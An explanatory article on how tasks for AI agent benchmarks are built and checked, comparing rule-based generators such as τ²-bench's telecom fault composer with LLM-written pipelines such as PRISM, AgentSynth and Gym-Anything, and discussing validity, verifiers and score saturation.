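# Rule-based and LLM-written tasks in agent benchmarks: how each is generated and verified

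## What a benchmark task contains and who can write it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Today it is usually built around a large language model (LLM). It acts in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen, an airline's booking database or a computer terminal. A benchmark is a collection of tasks in such an environment, with a way of scoring attempts so that researchers can compare agents.

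A task for an agent is usually judged by the state the agent leaves behind, whereas many older AI benchmarks compare the answer to a question with a key. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Such tasks take a lot of work to make. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that someone has to write the instruction, configure the environment, work out the correct sequence of tool calls (requests to functions such as "cancel this order") and confirm that the intended end state is consistent and reachable. Benchmarks often need hundreds of tasks, and existing ones soon become too easy for newer agents. So builders automate the work, either with a fixed program that composes tasks from known parts or with an LLM that writes them.

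### The four parts of a task

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, describe a task in a computer terminal as a bundle of four things: an instruction, an initial state, a reference solution and a verifier. The same four parts fit a household task in the style of *ALFWorld* (2020), a simulator in which the agent types short commands and reads descriptions of rooms:

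- Instruction: "Put the mug in the sink."
- Initial state: mug 1 stands on countertop 1, sink basin 1 is empty, and the agent is in the middle of the room.
- Reference solution: go to countertop 1, take mug 1, go to sink basin 1, put mug 1 in it.
- Verifier: a program that looks at the final state and passes the attempt if some object o and some receptacle r exist such that o is a mug, r is a sink basin and o is in r.

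The verifier's condition follows the logical form of ALFWorld's goals as printed in *NeSyPr* (2025), a paper on planning for household agents. The agent sees the instruction and whatever it observes as it moves about, but not the reference solution or the verifier.

The verifier checks only the end state, an approach Keren and colleagues call final-state evaluation. Any route is correct if it leads to the target state, so an agent that opens every drawer before it notices the countertop still passes. Because the score doesn't reflect the route, an agent that wanders for fifty steps scores the same as one that needs four.

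The length of a task is its horizon, and the mug task has a horizon of four steps. Papers measure horizon in different units. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) names action-sequence length and the number of subgoals as the conventional measures, and proposes instead the span over which an agent must keep track of what it knows, what is still hidden and what is out of date. For terminal tasks, Huang and colleagues find that papers usually report the number of turns or steps a model takes. They separate a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence. In ordinary usage, "long-horizon" just means many steps, but the number varies widely. The long tier of *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in simulated apartments, allows up to 60 steps. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which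 turns ordinary software into agent environments, includes 200 tasks that each require more than 200 steps.

### When a task is valid

A task is valid if an agent can reach a solution from the initial state, given the instruction, and the verifier accepts every final state that satisfies the instruction and rejects all others. Keren and colleagues define validity in nearly the same way, requiring that a program can check success and that the target state is achievable from the initial state and the user's instruction.

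The mug task is easy to break. If the mug is locked in a cabinet and there is no key in the house, the task can't be solved. If there are two mugs and the verifier accepts only mug 2, the task can be solved, but nothing in the instruction identifies the right mug. Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, had a similar problem. According to Anthropic, an audit showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assumed a particular path. The verifier can also be too loose. If it checks only that the mug has left the countertop, a mug on the floor passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in public software and a wrong repair can still pass the tests.

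Anthropic recommends storing a reference solution for every task, arguing that a solution that passes the verifier proves the task is solvable. Such a solution does prove that an accepted state can be reached in the environment. It is weaker evidence that the instruction contains enough information, because the solution's author may have known which mug the verifier accepts when the agent does not.

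Zhu and colleagues require more than reachability. Under their definition, an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Their example comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which some requests are impossible by design, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged booking. A trivial agent that returns empty responses also leaves the booking unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o. If only the end state of the database counts, these impossible requests meet both conditions for validity but measure very little, so a benchmark can meet both conditions and still be a poor test.

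### Who writes each part

A rule-based generator is a program that builds tasks from templates or parts by fixed rules. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to create office tasks for the command line, such as repairing an out-of-date calendar entry. Each scenario template has slots for details like a city, a recipient or a due date. The program fills the slots, sets up the files and records, writes the instruction, runs the intended workflow to get the reference commands, and generates the checks. The benchmark has 362 tasks from 17 scenarios. People still had to design each scenario, but they did so only once, and the program produces all four parts of a task from the same specification.

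*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE-Gen, a pipeline that produces training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In this pipeline, by contrast, LLMs write nearly every part of a task. One LLM receives an application and a set of basic abilities and writes an instruction with concrete filenames and values. Another prepares the initial state without doing the requested work. A third reads that state and writes the program that will grade attempts, and a fourth writes a finished end state along with several plausible wrong ones. A fixed program is used only in the last step, where it runs the grader on all these states to check whether the grader tells them apart.

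| Part | Rule-based generator | LLM-written task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A program fills the slots of a template | An LLM composes it from a list of abilities, a map of the scene or a likely user goal |
| Initial state | The program runs the template's setup with the same slot values | An LLM writes setup code or database records, or works from an existing scene |
| Reference solution | The program carries out the template's intended steps and stores them | An LLM writes the steps or a finished end state; sometimes a person's trial run takes their place |
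| Verifier | The program attaches the template's checks | An LLM writes a checking program, or the builders supply one |

Many systems combine rules with an LLM. *AppSelectBench* (2025), which tests whether an agent picks the right application for a job, joins small tasks into workflows and fills in their details partly by rule and partly by model. It then drops some of the steps from the description and has an LLM rephrase the rest to read like something a user would type. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) relies more on the LLM. Templates fix the applications and workflow of a smartphone task, and an LLM supplies the names, values and confusable distractors, as well as the starting data and expected outputs that the verifier needs.

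Keren and colleagues first sample a sequence of tool calls from a statistical model. An LLM then invents a customer, a request and the database records that would make that sequence the right response. In *ASPERA* (2025), a human developer and an LLM work together in one interactive session to produce the user's request, a program that sets the initial state and another that checks whether the agent succeeded.

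"Rule-based" and "LLM-written" describe parts of a task more accurately than whole benchmarks. Even a benchmark with a strictly rule-based generator may rely heavily on language models. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, a program composes the telephone-support tasks. But LLMs drafted the customer database, the tools and the policy that the agent must follow, people refined those drafts, and an LLM plays the customer during the test. Benchmarks also separated a task's logic from its wording before LLMs wrote tasks. In *ALFRED* (2019), a household benchmark, demonstrations came with formal plans, and crowd workers watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote about 25,000 matching instructions.

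### Deterministic generation and deterministic grading

People use "deterministic" for two largely unrelated properties. A deterministic generator produces the same tasks from the same inputs and random seed, and a deterministic grader gives the same verdict for the same final state.

PRISM grades tasks deterministically, although an LLM helps write them. The builders first extract a scene graph from each of five apartments. This is a structured record of the rooms, the objects, their states and the actions they permit. An LLM proposes instructions that fit the graph, and human annotators carry out each one in the simulator to confirm that it is clear and can be done. This process produced 300 tasks, and a second run of the LLM would very likely propose different ones. A fixed program grades every attempt by comparing the final state with the goal. *ComponentBench* (2026) also combines LLM-assisted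 authorship with a deterministic check on the end state. Its 2,910 tasks concern single pieces of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider.

The reverse pairing is also possible. The τ²-bench framework lets a builder attach conditions written in plain language, such as a requirement that the agent diagnosed the cause of a fault. A database lookup can't check a condition like that. Barres and colleagues leave such conditions out of their telephone-support tasks, which they grade only with functions that inspect the final state.

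Deterministic generation helps most when somebody wants to revise the tasks. It matters less once a benchmark is finished, because an LLM-written task saved to disk is as fixed as any other. Lai, Xia and colleagues stress that they can regenerate, audit and extend their tasks. If they correct a scenario and run the generator again, the correction reaches every task from that scenario. Builders who relied on an LLM have to repair tasks one at a time or produce a new batch. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, a survey of benchmarks for robots and simulated bodies, add that such builders must document their prompts, model versions and filtering rules.

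A faulty deterministic verifier gives the same wrong verdict every time. Scores can also vary under a fixed verifier because agents behave differently from run to run, which is why Anthropic advises several trials per task. When an LLM plays the customer, the customer's behavior varies too, and it can include errors. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 16% for their simulated telecom customer, with critical errors at 6%. For the simulated shopper in τ-bench's retail tasks, the rates were 40% and 12%.

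### Short tasks by rule, long tasks by model

Benchmark builders now commonly define short, controllable tasks in code and turn to LLMs for long ones. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a simulated kitchen for robots, follows a version of this approach. Its 65 atomic tasks each exercise a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob. For the 300 composite tasks, LLMs first named 60 kitchen activities, such as brewing coffee or storing leftovers, and then proposed task blueprints for each activity. Each blueprint gave a task name, a description, the objects and fixtures, and the sequence of skills. The researchers wrote the code themselves.

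The main argument for using rules to generate short tasks is control. If one fault corresponds to one setup call, one repair and one check, a person can inspect that unit and trust it wherever it reappears. Barres and colleagues list provable correctness, complete coverage of the domain and explicit control over complexity among the advantages of composing tasks this way. They also mention avoiding the manual effort and brittleness of hand-made suites.

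For long tasks, LLMs are attractive because they can suggest tasks that a benchmark's designers would not have thought of. A template-based generator, as Lai, Hu and colleagues note, can vary only the objects, conditions and events that its designers made available. *OpenComputer* (2026) deliberately uses the wider range that an LLM offers. Its generator proposes desktop tasks from realistic user goals before anyone considers which ones the existing checks can grade, and the pipeline then rejects proposals that are too short or too linear. The guidelines for Gym-Anything's long tasks state that chaining many subtasks together does not make a task hard, and that difficulty should come from the domain and from planning. This principle is plausible, but the guidelines offer no test of it. A fluent instruction from an LLM may also mention an object that is absent from the scene or an action the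 robot cannot perform, so according to the survey, the effort saved on coming up with tasks goes into validating them.

Either method can produce short or long tasks. *Beyond Needle(s) in the Embodied Haystack* (2025) builds long tasks by chaining household subtasks from templates, with a classical planner working out the actions. In one example, the final goal arrives at step 670 and depends on a tomato seen at step 17. *SCOPER* (2026) has 870 household tasks, of which 200 combine two or three templates. LLMs also write short tasks, as in ComponentBench. Asking a model for composite activities does not guarantee long tasks, since most of the 365 kitchen tasks need only one or two subtasks, although a few need 15 or more.

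The usual division is a convention supported by reasonable arguments. It assumes that the long tasks an LLM writes can be carried out in the environment, and that they require something of an agent that a chain of simple tasks would not.

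## How a rule-based generator builds tasks from atomic parts

Every task in the telecom section of τ²-bench comes from a small set of coded faults. A customer contacts a phone company because a phone has no signal, has slow or broken mobile data, or can't send picture messages (MMS). The company's agent can look up the account and change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can operate the phone. Barres and colleagues call this arrangement dual control. The LLM that plays the customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it.

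### From a fault to a task

The generator's smallest unit, the atomic subtask, is one thing that is wrong with the phone or the account. It has three sets of function calls:

- Initialization functions create the fault. For airplane mode, the call is `set_airplane_mode(True)`.
- Solution functions repair it, here with `toggle_airplane_mode()`.
- Assertion functions state what must be true at the end, for example `assert_service_status("connected")`.

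Initialization and assertion functions may use anything in the simulator's databases, but solution functions may use only tools that the agent or the customer has. Otherwise, a stored solution could edit the database directly, and it would not show what an agent can do.

Mutually exclusive or alternative faults share a group. For instance, a phone's network setting might be wrong in several ways, but only one at a time. To build a composite task, the program takes at most one fault from each group. It puts all their initialization calls first, then all their solution calls, and uses all their assertions as the final check. Grouping also keeps the combined solution coherent. Some of the phone's tools are toggles, so if two faults in one task both required the airplane-mode toggle, the second repair would undo the first.

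*Tau3 Bench*, an unsigned guide to the benchmark's public code, describes how the program starts from a working phone, breaks it, and then runs repair functions that inspect the broken phone and return the tool calls needed. Some faults have no repair, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN, which the agent can't unlock. The expected response is then a transfer to human support. There are 32 tasks of this kind, and their verifier checks for the transfer as well as the final state.

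### Counting the combinations

For a group with n faults, the program has n + 1 choices, because it can also take none. The number of non-empty combinations is therefore the product of (1 + group size) over all groups, minus 1 for the case where every group contributes nothing:

N = (1 + n₁)(1 + n₂)…(1 + nₖ) − 1

With at most one fault from each group, groups of 2, 1 and 3 faults give 3 × 2 × 4 − 1 = 23 combinations. Six of them contain one fault, 11 contain two and 6 contain three. If any of the six faults could occur together, there would be 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, so the grouping removes 40.

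The telecom generator has 15 groups. Even with a single fault in each, the formula would give 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 combinations, but the full set has 2,285 tasks. According to *Tau3 Bench*, the code composes tasks separately for each of the three complaints (service, mobile data and picture messages) and merges the results. This replaces one large product with a sum of smaller ones. In the example above, putting the first two groups under one complaint and the third under another would leave 5 + 3 = 8 combinations.

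Validators then reject combinations that don't fit the complaint. A picture-message task can include a service fault, since a phone without a signal can't send pictures, but it must also include at least one fault specific to picture messages. If the small example required a fault from the group of three, 18 of the 23 combinations would remain.

Barres and colleagues sampled 114 of the 2,285 tasks for the benchmark, balancing them across complaints and numbers of faults. A plain random draw would favor medium-sized combinations because there are more of them.

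| Faults in the task | Service | Mobile data | Picture messages | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 51 |
| 4 or 5 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 34 |
| 6 or 7 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| 8 or 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

### One phone, two tests

The generator has two automatic tests. One runs the initialization functions and then all the solution functions, and checks that every assertion holds. The other checks that the task is not resolved before the last solution function runs.

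An example from Barres and colleagues combines two faults: airplane mode is on, and the SIM card is out of place. The reference solution has two calls, both made by the customer, and one assertion checks that the phone has service.

| Moment | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working phone | off | seated | connected | holds |
| After initialization | on | unseated | none | fails |
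| After `toggle_airplane_mode()` | off | unseated | none | fails |
| After `reseat_sim_card()` | off | seated | connected | holds |

The last row satisfies the first test, and the two rows above it satisfy the second.

The second test catches faults that a task lists but the code doesn't create. Suppose the code was supposed to remove the SIM card but a bug left it in place. Turning off airplane mode would then restore service, the assertion would hold one step early, and the test would fail. Without this test, the benchmark would contain a one-fault task labeled as a two-fault task.

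The second test can miss a useless first step if the program only checks the state after each successive repair. Suppose a task's first fault has no effect on service but its second one does. Service stays down until the last repair, so the task passes, although an agent could ignore the first fault. A stricter version would leave out each repair in turn and require the assertions to fail every time. Barres and colleagues describe the test in a single sentence that fits either version. The phone task in the example would pass both, because a properly seated SIM card doesn't provide service while airplane mode is on.

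The two-step reference solution contains the repairs but not the diagnosis. In a transcript of an agent solving this task alone, with direct access to the customer's tools, the agent makes eight calls, six of which look up the customer, two phone lines, the device, the network status and the SIM card. The reference solution proves that the task can be solved, but it is a poor estimate of how many steps an agent will need.

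### The number of faults as a difficulty control

Each additional fault usually needs its own diagnosis and repair, so Barres and colleagues use the number of subtasks as a proxy for difficulty. A builder can make harder tasks by combining more subtasks, without writing anything new. The agent can't tell from a complaint such as "No Service" whether there are two faults or five, so it has to keep looking when the first repair doesn't help.

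In the original experiments, success fell as the number of subtasks rose for both models in the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The paper plots this trend without stating values for each number of subtasks. Success was close to zero when a task required more than seven actions and the agent had to work through the customer.

Success does fall as the number of faults rises, but the type of complaint changes too. In the table of sampled tasks, all ten tasks with eight or nine faults concern picture messages, and no service task has more than five faults. Service tasks need 2.3 actions on average, while picture-message tasks need 6.0, with a maximum of 12. A drop in success between two faults and nine therefore reflects both more faults and a harder kind of problem. Comparing tasks with the same type of complaint would separate the two effects, but the sample has only two service tasks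 with five faults and three mobile-data tasks with seven.

The proxy fails when a fault has no repair. If the SIM card is locked, the right response is a single transfer, however many other faults the phone has. This probably explains why some service tasks need only one action.

Dual control also made the tasks harder. Barres and colleagues compared the normal setup, in which the agent has to guide the customer, with a "no-user" mode, in which the agent receives a written ticket and operates every tool itself. The success rate was lower in the normal setup, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The gap was 30 to 40 points on short tasks and less than 20 on long ones, where agents often failed even when working alone.

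Poor communication accounts for only part of that loss. The ticket contains the problem and the success criteria, and the agent would otherwise have to get some of this information from the customer. The no-user mode also removes any mistakes the simulated customer makes. In a third condition, the researchers gave the agent the correct sequence of tool calls and left it to guide the customer through them. Scores rose above those in the normal setup, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1, so working out the repair was also part of the difficulty.

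### Where the benchmark stands now

When the telecom tasks appeared in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of them, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. These scores are long out of date, though a lay summary by Barres and colleagues for the 2026 ICML conference still presents 34–49% as the level of the best current assistants. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported 98.2% for that model and 71.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported 99.25% for that model, 98.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 98.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two models lead the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with 99.1%, which is one failure in 114 tasks.

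The telecom tasks no longer distinguish strong agents. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced them in its index of model intelligence with a newer banking benchmark from the same family. The nine tests it lists for version 5.0.1 of the index include neither the telecom tasks nor the banking benchmark. Keren and colleagues also describe τ²-bench as increasingly saturated, and they built a harder set, τᶜ-Bench, on top of it.

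These scores also show the limits of controlling difficulty by adding faults. The ten tasks with eight or nine faults make up almost 9% of the sample, so an agent that scores 99% must be solving nearly all of them. Within the benchmark's range, adding faults no longer makes tasks hard for the best agents. Tasks that require searching through documents were still hard in March 2026. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports on its page *tau knowledge* that GPT-5.2 passed only 25.5% of the new banking tasks when they came out. Barres and colleagues explain that the agent has to find the relevant policy among 698 documents and sometimes discover from them which tools exist.

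### Templates with a planner

The telecom generator needs a person to write a repair for every fault. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can remove that requirement. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used a solver this way for Language Rearrangement, a household benchmark they introduced in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. It has 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test tasks, too many to write solutions for by hand. The benchmark's generator fills instruction templates with objects and furniture from a particular house, adds rephrasings, and uses the solver to check that the resulting task is feasible.

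Classical planners use a representation that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute introduced around 1970 with a system called STRIPS. A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it happens, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. For example, picking up an apple might require that the robot is at the counter, its gripper is empty, and the apple is on the counter. Afterward, the robot is holding the apple, and the apple is no longer on the counter. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for planning problems. One file describes the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

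The instruction "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge" might be set in a house where the apple is on the left counter and the fridge is closed. If opening a door requires an empty gripper, the robot has to open the fridge before it fetches the apple. A planner can find that order by search. Running a stored solution for "get the apple" and then one for "open the fridge" would fail because the robot would reach the fridge with its gripper full. Telecom tasks can be joined end to end because their faults are designed so that one repair doesn't block another. If the house has no apple, or the fridge won't open, a complete search of a finite set of states ends without a plan, and the program can drop the instruction.

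The program has to turn logical wording into concrete goals before a planner can use it. "Put all the apples in the fridge" becomes a list of goals, one for each apple in the house. "If the fridge is open, put an apple there; otherwise put it on the table" becomes a single goal once the program looks up whether the fridge is open. The agent has to work out these goals itself by exploring the house through a camera on the robot's head. A plan therefore proves that the goal is reachable, but not that the agent can discover which goal applies.

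A planner also can't check what words mean. In one test instruction from Language Rearrangement, the speaker is hungry for "something sweet and healthy" and wants the robot to leave a snack on the table. A planner can confirm that the robot can carry an apple to the table, but someone had to decide that an apple counts as sweet and healthy, and whether a banana does too.

### Templates that depend on the scene

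The household benchmark *SCOPER* (2026) uses templates in which the instruction leaves part of the goal unspecified. Each template specifies the roles objects play, the initial conditions, the goal as a set of logical conditions, patterns for the instruction, and optional events such as a slipped grasp. All 35 base templates work in one of the benchmark's two simulators, and 32 work in the other. Each simulator has ten instances of every template it supports, plus 100 composite tasks that chain two or three subtasks.

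The agent's call budget grows with the number of subtasks. In the easier of the two modes, an agent may make 24 calls for one subtask, 36 for two and 48 for three, plus extra calls to recover from a planned failure. The program checks each instance statically, and then a scripted teacher with full access to the simulator must complete the instance before it enters the benchmark.

Much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the instruction. "Clean the dishware that needs cleaning" doesn't specify which dishes are dirty, and a template about making a kitchen safe may or may not include a running faucet. The agent has to find these details in images. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2026, completed 42.1% of the tasks in the easier mode, against 95.4% for people. These tasks have at most three subtasks, while agents now solve nearly all the telecom tasks, which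 have up to nine. The number of subtasks therefore can't be used to measure difficulty across environments. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways, most obviously in that only one requires vision.

A rule-based generator can also produce matched pairs of tasks, which would be awkward to write one at a time. For each of the 180 test tasks in which something goes wrong during execution, the program can build a second version with the same template, scene and starting state but without the failure. The difference in success between the two versions measures how well an agent recovers. Every model scored lower on the versions with failures.

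### What "provable correctness" covers

Barres and colleagues say that their generator ensures the "provable correctness" of its tasks. The claim is sound if it means that a stated sequence of tool calls leads from the initial state to one where all the coded assertions hold. The program has run that sequence in the simulator, which is as good as a proof if the simulator is deterministic. Many hand-written tasks lack this guarantee.

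However, the proof assumes that the functions are correct and the assertions are adequate. People corrected the LLM-drafted simulator until it passed its unit tests, but it could still contain errors. An assertion that checks too little would also pass both automatic tests. In one telecom scenario, the customer is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data but doesn't want to change plans. If the assertions covered only the phone's connection and speed, an agent that changed the plan anyway could still pass. The builders can add an assertion about the plan, but neither test would detect that it was missing.

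The tests also don't check the agent's policy, which LLMs drafted from the finished tasks and their solutions. If the policy omitted a necessary repair or described it badly, the proof would still hold, but the task would be harder or even impossible for an agent that followed the policy. The policy's wording affected scores. When Barres and colleagues used a version with more explicit workflows, both models did slightly better in the normal setup and in the no-user mode. Both did worse when they were also given the correct sequence of calls, perhaps because the two sets of directions were confusing together.

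The proof also doesn't cover the conversation, and a simulated customer who hangs up early can make a provably solvable task impossible to complete in that run. In a sample of 50 conversations, the simulated telecom customer made errors in 16%, including critical errors in 6% that kept the agent from completing the task. That 6% is only three conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. For its Claude Opus 4.5 tests, Anthropic added instructions to the customer's prompt because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly.

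Later results nonetheless show that almost all the telecom tasks can be solved in practice, since agents working through a simulated customer have completed 98 or 99% of them. The hand-written airline tasks have had more problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline set and 87.8% after Anthropic corrected errors in how the tasks were set up and graded. *SABER* (2025), an audit of the older τ-bench tasks, found contradictory booking policies in the airline section and, in the retail section, instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for customers with several cards on file. When Sierra released the next version of the benchmark in March 2026, it announced fixes to the generated telecom tasks as well as the airline and retail ones. The problems included wrong expected actions and ambiguous wording, but the announcement doesn't say which of these affected telecom.

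The proof does not show that the tasks are realistic. The telecom database has four customers, nine phone lines and five plans, and the generator combines faults whenever the rules permit it, whether or not those faults tend to occur together. A caller with nine separate faults is a useful test of persistence but is probably rare. A typo in a template also appears in every task built from it. One printed scenario begins "You mobile data is not working properly."

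## How a language model writes a long-horizon task

In a rule-based generator, people have already coded every fault, repair and check. An LLM doesn't have these parts, so builders have to give it other material to work from. Some supply a map of the environment, while others supply small tasks that an agent has just carried out or records of agents failing.

### Prompting from a map of the environment

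In PRISM's scene graph, each room of an apartment is a node, and links join rooms that share a doorway. Each object is also a node, with a link to its room, a class such as "lamp", a state such as on or off, and one of seven types that determine what an agent can do with it. For example, a lamp is a switch, so an agent can turn it on but can't pick it up.

The prompt combines this graph with a household scenario, such as setting up a study space, and the rules for one of three tiers. Lim and colleagues ended up with 300 tasks:

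| Tier | What the prompt requires | Sample task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | An explicit instruction that names one or two objects | Move the mouse to the dresser | 120 |
| Reasoning | Something a person might say, without naming the object | The room is dim and the speaker needs more light | 90 |
| Long-horizon | At least three objects and at least two changes of state | Tidy up: put the pillow on the end table and the mouse on the desk, and close the toilet cover | 90 |

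An LLM prompted to use only the objects on a list may still name something else, so Lim and colleagues go too far when they say that the scene graph structurally prevents instructions that sound plausible but can't be carried out. The safeguard is the human check in the simulator, where annotators judge whether a task fits within 60 steps, whether the instruction is clear enough for its tier, and whether every object is within reach. The team revises or discards tasks that fail. The paper gives the number of tasks that passed but not the number of candidates, so it doesn't show how often the LLM got a task right the first time.

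The check also let through wording that names the object the agent was supposed to infer. In one of the printed reasoning tasks, the speaker says that someone left the oven door open and that it needs closing.

The long-horizon tasks involve 3.7 objects on average and never more than five. They aren't always the hardest. GPT-5.2 solved 80.0% of them but only 72.2% of the reasoning tasks, even though its successful runs averaged 30 steps on the long-horizon tasks and 24 on the reasoning tasks. The long-horizon tasks name each chore, which leaves the agent little to work out. Length did hurt the weakest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 70.0% of the reasoning tasks and 20.0% of the long-horizon ones.

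### Chaining small tasks that an agent has already done

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, avoid asking an LLM to imagine a long task all at once. Their pipeline runs on a virtual Ubuntu desktop and builds each task in stages:

1. An LLM receives a screenshot and a randomly chosen persona, such as a college senior, and proposes a task that should take at most five actions.
2. An agent attempts the task, with a limit of ten steps.
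3. Another LLM examines the screenshots and decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the agent got only partway, an LLM rewrites the description to match what the agent actually did.
4. An LLM looks at the current screen and the history so far, and proposes a follow-up task. The prompt lists proposals that proved too hard and asks for something simpler.
5. After several rounds, an LLM merges the subtasks into one instruction. Merging the first n subtasks gives a task at difficulty level n, up to level 6.

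In one example, the persona is a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College. The agent searched for the college's academic calendar and found the graduation date. It then opened a calendar application, scrolled back to June 2024, created an event with a note about bringing a gown, and added a reminder. The level-6 instruction, which is about 50 words long, asks for the date, the event, the note and the reminder.

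Xie and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the merged task to "information asymmetry" between the writer and the solver. The writing pipeline handles one small subtask at a time, starting from a state it has already reached, and it can drop a proposal that fails or reword one to match what happened. The solver gets the whole assignment at once. It has to work out the order of the steps and remember the graduation date while switching applications, and it can't change the goal when it gets stuck.

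Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent completes any one subtask 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing six in a row is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A writer with the same success rate that can retry each subtask until it works needs an average of 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 subtask attempts to produce the full chain.

The pipeline produced more than 6,000 tasks for about $0.60 per trajectory (the record of a full chain of six subtasks). Level-6 tasks typically need 40 to 60 steps. Xie and colleagues estimate that each task in OSWorld, a benchmark that people wrote for the same desktop environment, cost between $8.80 and $110, depending on the assumed wage. Their pipeline is fully automated, so the $0.60 doesn't include human checking of the result.

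They tested four models on 50 tasks from each level:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

People solved 14 of 20 tasks at level 6. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the table is useful for its trend, not as a guide to what agents can do now.

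The best model solved only 18% of level-1 tasks, although each is a single subtask that the writing pipeline's agent had completed within ten steps. Information asymmetry can't explain why scores start so low, but the pipeline's agent and the tested models also had different tools. The pipeline's agent used GPT-4.1 to plan and a separate OpenAI model to find where to click. The tested models had to do both themselves, and they often failed because of inaccurate clicks.

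The scores at the upper levels are too low to interpret closely, since 4% is only two tasks out of 50. An LLM graded these runs, and human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 89 of 100 trajectories sampled from the pipeline. An 11% error rate could easily create or hide two successes.

A higher level number also does not always mean more work. In one printed example, the fifth subtask ends with selecting spreadsheet data to start a pivot table, and the sixth only repeats that step, so the merged instructions for levels 5 and 6 describe the same work. In the graduation example, the later instructions omit the scrolling step because creating an event doesn't require it.

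Merging introduces another weakness, because an agent has carried out the subtasks but no agent has carried out the merged instruction as written. The level-3 version of the graduation task asks the agent to open the calendar to "view or record" the date, which are different outcomes. Human reviewers judged 87% of the tasks feasible and realistic, and the other 13% fell short even though an agent had already carried out their subtasks.

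### Writing from observed failures

*Gym-Anything* includes a set of 200 long tasks called CUA-World-Long. Each task uses a different application and targets things that agents do badly. For each application, a coding agent (Claude Code) reads the records of earlier attempts at existing tasks and looks for recurring failures.

The coding agent's notes on 3D Slicer, a medical imaging program, cover 34 attempts, none of which passed. In one of them, the agent had to measure the aorta. It spent four steps opening the measuring tool and the remaining 16 scrolling through image slices looking for the best one, and it never placed a measurement. The highest-scoring attempt, with 31 points out of 100, placed its measurement on the first suitable slice. The coding agent concluded that agents don't commit when they are unsure, and it designed a task that requires such judgments across several anatomical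 structures.

The coding agent then writes the setup and grading scripts, starts the application, and works through 12 checks, such as whether the data files are valid and whether the software can perform every required operation. Next, it compares the expected answers with the data files and with sources on the web. People reviewed all 200 tasks and had the agent revise those that fell short.

To enforce the guideline against chaining subtasks, the coding agent has to reject candidates that merely repeat one operation many times. The closest thing to a test for this is a word limit, with tasks that take more than 250 words to describe considered padded. This is a weak filter, since AgentSynth's graduation task is a plain chain of subtasks and would pass at roughly 200 words below the limit.

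The resulting tasks appear to be harder than the ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of the regular test tasks with a limit of 200 steps, but only 7.5% of the long ones with a limit of 500 steps or $5. This comparison can't separate the effect of targeting known failures from the effect of length. Removing the $5 limit raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the long tasks from 3.0% to 27.5%, at about $18 per attempt, which was the best result when *Gym-Anything* appeared in April 2026. Those unrestricted runs averaged 242 steps, including the failed ones, so some attempts must have been much shorter.

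Designing tasks from an agent's failures carries a risk, because an agent can also fail when the task itself is broken. A pipeline that treats a grader's error as a weakness in the agent would design its next task around a problem that doesn't exist. *Gym-Anything* bases its failure analysis on scores from a model that reviews screenshots of each attempt, because many of its grading programs might be faulty.

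### How well models do as authors

All three pipelines check and revise the LLM's work, so the finished tasks are weak evidence of how well the LLM writes tasks on its own. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, though with tasks meant for training models rather than evaluating them.

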